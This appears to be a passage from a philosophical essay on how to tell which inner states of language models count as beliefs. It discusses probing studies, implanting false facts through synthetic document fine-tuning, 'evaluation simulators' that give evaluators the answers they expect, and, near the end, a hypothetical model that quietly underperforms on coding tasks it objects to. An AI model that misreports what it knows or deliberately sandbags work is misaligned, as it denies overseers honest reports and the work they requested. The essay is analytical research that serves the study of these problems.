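A better example is a system that instantly recognises every arithmetical fact. It would treat "the code is 107" and "the code is the 28th prime number" alike in every bet and conversation, whatever the wording. A representationalist could still say the system has two beliefs, because only one of them involves the concept of a prime number, whereas under the criterion it has one. This is a real disagreement, but it is hard to say what evidence could settle it. The disagreement doesn't arise for current language models, because they respond differently to equivalent wordings.

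### Which inner states are beliefs

Representationalists still have to say which of a system's inner states are its beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for counting an inner state as a belief. They prefer to look inside language models partly because nobody can really pay a model for its bets, whereas researchers can read and change any of its internal activity. They also say that models don't plan over long periods. Coding agents now do, but the point about payment still holds.

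A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree:

| Condition | What it requires | Where behaviour comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly correct on subjects where the model should know the facts | Correct beliefs should help explain why the model performs well |
| Coherence | The states fit together logically and don't change when a sentence is reworded | Coherent beliefs should also help explain good performance |
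| Uniformity | The same method of reading the state works across subjects | Nowhere directly, as this mainly makes the state useful to researchers |
| Use | The model relies on the state, as it would on a belief, to determine its output | The test is whether changing the state changes what the model does |

High accuracy alone doesn't show that a probe detects truth. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier examined probes that identified true statements more than 80% of the time, but accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when they added negated statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France". A probe might also detect whether most Westerners accept a statement, or whether it is easy to verify online. These properties match truth on the usual test questions but differ from it elsewhere, so probes, like behavioural tests, can miss differences that the questions don't cover.

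To illustrate what they mean by use, Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. Researchers change the model's internal activity for "umbrellas help keep people dry" so that it resembles the activity for a false statement. If the model then recommends the newspaper instead of the umbrella, it was probably using that state as a belief. This test requires access to the model's internals, but researchers judge the result by what the model recommends.

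The coherence condition causes a problem for counting beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein want "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" to receive the same measured belief, which is sensible if we want a reliable measurement. But a model with one credence for prompts about rain and another for prompts about dry days would score badly on coherence, and we couldn't tell from the score whether it had two beliefs, one belief that the probe measured badly, or none. Friedman and Duede similarly doubt that probes alone could discover fragmented beliefs, because each context may bring out a different belief and researchers have to observe the system in many contexts.

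In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested all four conditions. In large models, accuracy was strong, and changing the activity along the direction a probe identified reliably changed what the models did. Probes trained on varied data found much the same direction for truth across subjects. Coherence was only moderate. This is good evidence that some inner states work like beliefs, and part of that evidence comes from behaviour.

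### A log of an AI system's thoughts

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, sets the more ambitious goal of explaining an AI system in terms of *propositional attitudes*, which are states such as believing, wanting or supposing that something is the case. He calls this *propositional interpretability*, and its central challenge is to build a "thought log" that records all the system's important attitudes over time.

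Knowing which concepts are active in a system doesn't show which proposition it is representing. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". We also need to know the system's attitude to the proposition, because believing that a war has begun is very different from having the goal of starting one. A log of a system's beliefs and goals would also have to cover beliefs that aren't currently active. Chalmers places these in a neural network's weights, and its active thoughts in the changing activity that the weights produce.

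He traces the project back to Lewis's and Davidson's interpreters. Only Lewis's interpreter can look inside the person, and so could find the lookup table that Block's machine uses to choose its replies. Davidson's interpreter could discover the table only if the conversation ran longer than the table covered.

Friedman and Duede argue that work of this kind has to rely on behaviour too. They also warn that researchers may find only the concepts they looked for. For example, some language models learn to play the board game Othello from lists of moves and seem to keep track of the board internally, but probes for this gave very different results depending on whether the researchers described the board in terms of black and white or "my turn" and "your turn".

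Labels such as "belief" and "goal" also describe what a state does. Imagine that a probe finds a system representing an earthquake in Lima. If the system sends rescue teams there, it probably believes one has happened. If it is supposing one for the sake of argument, it may work out the consequences without sending anyone. A representationalist can look for the difference inside the system, but first has to know which internal differences go with which kinds of action. Goldstein and Levinstein make a related point about Jerry Fodor's representationalism, under which a state counts as a belief only if it plays the right role in the larger system.

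The same difficulty arises in deciding how many entries the log should have. On one standard view that Chalmers describes, propositions are built from concepts, so "it will rain" and "it won't be dry" could be two entries. If propositions are instead sets of possible worlds, the two sentences express the same proposition and need only one entry. Finding two patterns of activity wouldn't settle this, because the patterns might be like the robot's two files. But researchers could change one pattern, leave the other alone, and check whether any of the model's plans change. They can't do this by talking to the model, because telling it something about the rain will usually affect both patterns. Access to the internals therefore makes the criterion much easier to apply.

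### Errors that a model doesn't mention

A model's internal activity sometimes carries information that its answers leave out. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, gave small models arithmetic problems with two to four steps and replaced one of the earlier answers with a wrong one. If the correct result of a step was 36, for example, the text might show the model's answer as 37 or 360. The models were Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, and Qwen3-4B with and without extended reasoning.

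The probes scored a context with an error higher than one without more than 98% of the time, and more than 91% of the time for kinds of error absent from their training data. The models' responses showed almost no sign of this difference. Without extended reasoning, no model hedged in any of its 258 runs. When the researchers asked for a confidence score, the answers clustered at the two ends of the scale, and the models were wrong at about the same rate at both ends.

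Goel and colleagues claim only that probes can decode the error from the models' activity, and leave open whether the models use this information. The probes could not predict which errors would lead to a wrong final answer, scoring between 47% and 53%, where guessing scores 50%. When the researchers had the models redo the faulty step, the probes detected an error much less often, but the final answers got no better. These results are not enough to conclude that the models believed there was an error and did not report it.

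Carrying information isn't enough to make an internal signal a belief, since tree rings carry information too. A signal that could never affect anything the model does would fail the condition of use, and there would be little reason to call it a belief. If it could affect something, such as the model's answer to "Was the last step correct?", behaviour could reveal it as well. In this experiment, the probes picked up a distinction that the model's stated confidence didn't show. Other behaviour could still show it, and the probe results suggest which questions to ask next.

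### Facts that researchers implant

Researchers can also try to give a model a false belief and compare it with the model's ordinary ones. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Believe It or Not* with 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, including the claim that people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. One method was to put a persuasive text in the prompt. Another, *synthetic document fine-tuning*, continued the model's training on 40,000 invented documents that treated the claim as true, mixed with ordinary web pages.

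Prompted and trained models behaved similarly on everyday tasks. Both generally used the false claims in practical work, such as writing code for a smart oven, and in rough estimates, such as a bakery's maintenance budget. They differed when the researchers told them to question what they had learned, or had another model argue with them. The prompted models often gave up the false claim, while the trained models mostly kept it unless it was absurd. These harder behavioural tests revealed a difference that standard truth probes had missed, since the probes classified most of the implanted claims as true in both kinds of model.

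One of the absurd claims was that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, when it really weakens with the square. The trained model used the false law to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Its behaviour alone shows that an access table would need two rows for this model.

In a stricter probing test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 claims they hadn't implanted. They trained each probe to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 claims, then tested it on the remaining one. The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones. A false claim might therefore guide a model's behaviour as a true one would, while the model's internal activity still differs between the two.

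The probe appears to find a distinction that behaviour doesn't show, but Slocum and colleagues caution that "distinguishability does not necessarily imply disbelief". Their invented documents contained more words for surprise than ordinary web pages, and the probe may have picked up traces of this. They also worry that a clever model could use such traces to infer that a claim in the documents is false. The model would then behave differently in some possible situation, so the difference would not be purely internal.

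Internal evidence matters more when training has targeted the behaviour itself. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a single model, usually Qwen3-8B, to treat anything in a marked part of the prompt as fact. On simple questions about new false claims, the share of responses that acted on the claim rose from 9% to 86% after training on 10,000 other claims. They then rewarded the model for acting on a claim without naming the prompt as its source. A model could earn this reward by believing the claim or by learning to act on it without believing it.

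Sutradhar and Roger used a *Jacobian lens* to tell these apart. It translates activity in a model's middle layers into words. They counted words such as "false" and "wrong" when each model processed text that treated a false claim as true. The lens produced many of these words for the original model but very few for the trained model. This is some evidence that the trained model wasn't internally rejecting the claims.

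However, the lens gave similar readings for models that had each learned a single false claim from synthetic documents, even though those models held on to the claim more firmly when a user said that authoritative sources contradicted it. Behaviour under challenge again revealed a difference that the internal measurement did not detect.

### Honest answers and expected answers

Untested differences are most worrying when people can't check the answers. *Eliciting latent knowledge* is the problem of training an AI system to report honestly what it believes, including about things its developers can't observe. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on what training can guarantee.

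In one of their examples, an AI reads reports of temperature, rainfall and wind, and the developers ask it whether the sun was shining. The developers have no direct record of the sunshine, so they reward answers that match their own best guess. An honest answer is the one that the AI itself thinks most likely. If it observes $o$ and $P_A$ gives its credences, the answer $y$ is honest when

$$P_A(Y = y \mid o) \ge P_A(Y = \hat{y} \mid o) \quad \text{for every possible answer } \hat{y}$$

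An AI with a credence of 0.6 in sunshine and 0.4 in cloud should therefore say that it was sunny.

Suppose the developers ask 1,000 questions during training, and their best guess is right every time. An honest AI that also guesses right every time earns 1,000 points. An *evaluation simulator*, an AI that gives whichever answer it expects the developers to believe, earns 1,000 points too. Later, the developers believe a sunny day was cloudy because of a faulty instrument, but both AIs can tell that the instrument is broken. The honest AI says "sunny" and the simulator says "cloudy", although both may be equally confident that it was sunny.

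The theorem makes three main assumptions: the reward depends on the evaluator's best guess, the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, and the training method does not favour any of the systems that perform perfectly in training over the others. Under these assumptions, training *may* produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest system. A second theorem shows that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the AI can learn to predict, every fully capable system will be a simulator. For example, if the developers always take cold days to be cloudy, saying "cloudy" on a cold, sunny day gets more reward than telling the truth.

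Friedl and colleagues also assume that the AI and its developers divide the world into the same variables, that every question is clear, and that the AI isn't mistaken about what it observes. These simplifications make honesty easier to define, so dropping them probably wouldn't make the problem easier.

The main theorem depends heavily on the assumption that training favours neither honesty nor simulation. It wouldn't apply if honesty were easier to learn, or if developers could use the system's internals to favour honest systems. It therefore doesn't show that honest AI is impossible or that simulators are likely. It also doesn't support the claim that an honest system and a simulator can differ only internally, since it assumes that the evaluator would sometimes be wrong, and the two would then give different answers.

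Asking for choices instead of statements doesn't avoid the problem if people still grade the choices. A simulator that advises on solar power could recommend whatever looks right to someone who thinks the day was cloudy. A better test uses questions that the testers can answer but the usual evaluator would get wrong. For instance, testers could plant a bug that an ordinary reviewer would miss and ask whether the program is correct. An honest system that had found the bug would report it, while a simulator would call the program correct. This method can't directly test the cases that matter most, where nobody knows the answer.

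### Poor work without ignorance

A system could also hide what it knows by doing bad work. Suppose a developer gives a model 100 pairs of coding tasks. Both tasks in a pair need the same skills, but one is for a project the model objects to, such as software for spying on employees, and the other is for a project it has no reason to resist. The model solves 60 of the neutral tasks but only 40 of the others, and never mentions that it is holding back.

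The model probably knew how to do the spying tasks it failed, because it did better on other work that needed the same skills. Unwillingness would explain the failures better, especially if the gap in performance was widest for the projects that the model criticised most when asked about them. The developer would still have to check that the descriptions of those projects weren't longer or more confusing.

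Here again, beliefs and desires explain actions only together, so a model's failure to fix a bug doesn't by itself show what it believes. The model may not know where the bug is, or it may know and not want the program to work. Someone who ignored the second possibility could wrongly conclude that the model had one belief when writing code and another when answering questions about it. A probe might find the correct fix in the model's internal activity, but the arithmetic experiments show that such activity can contain information that doesn't improve a model's answers. Giving the model the same bug in a task it has no reason to resist would provide better evidence, because a successful fix would show that it could use what it knew.
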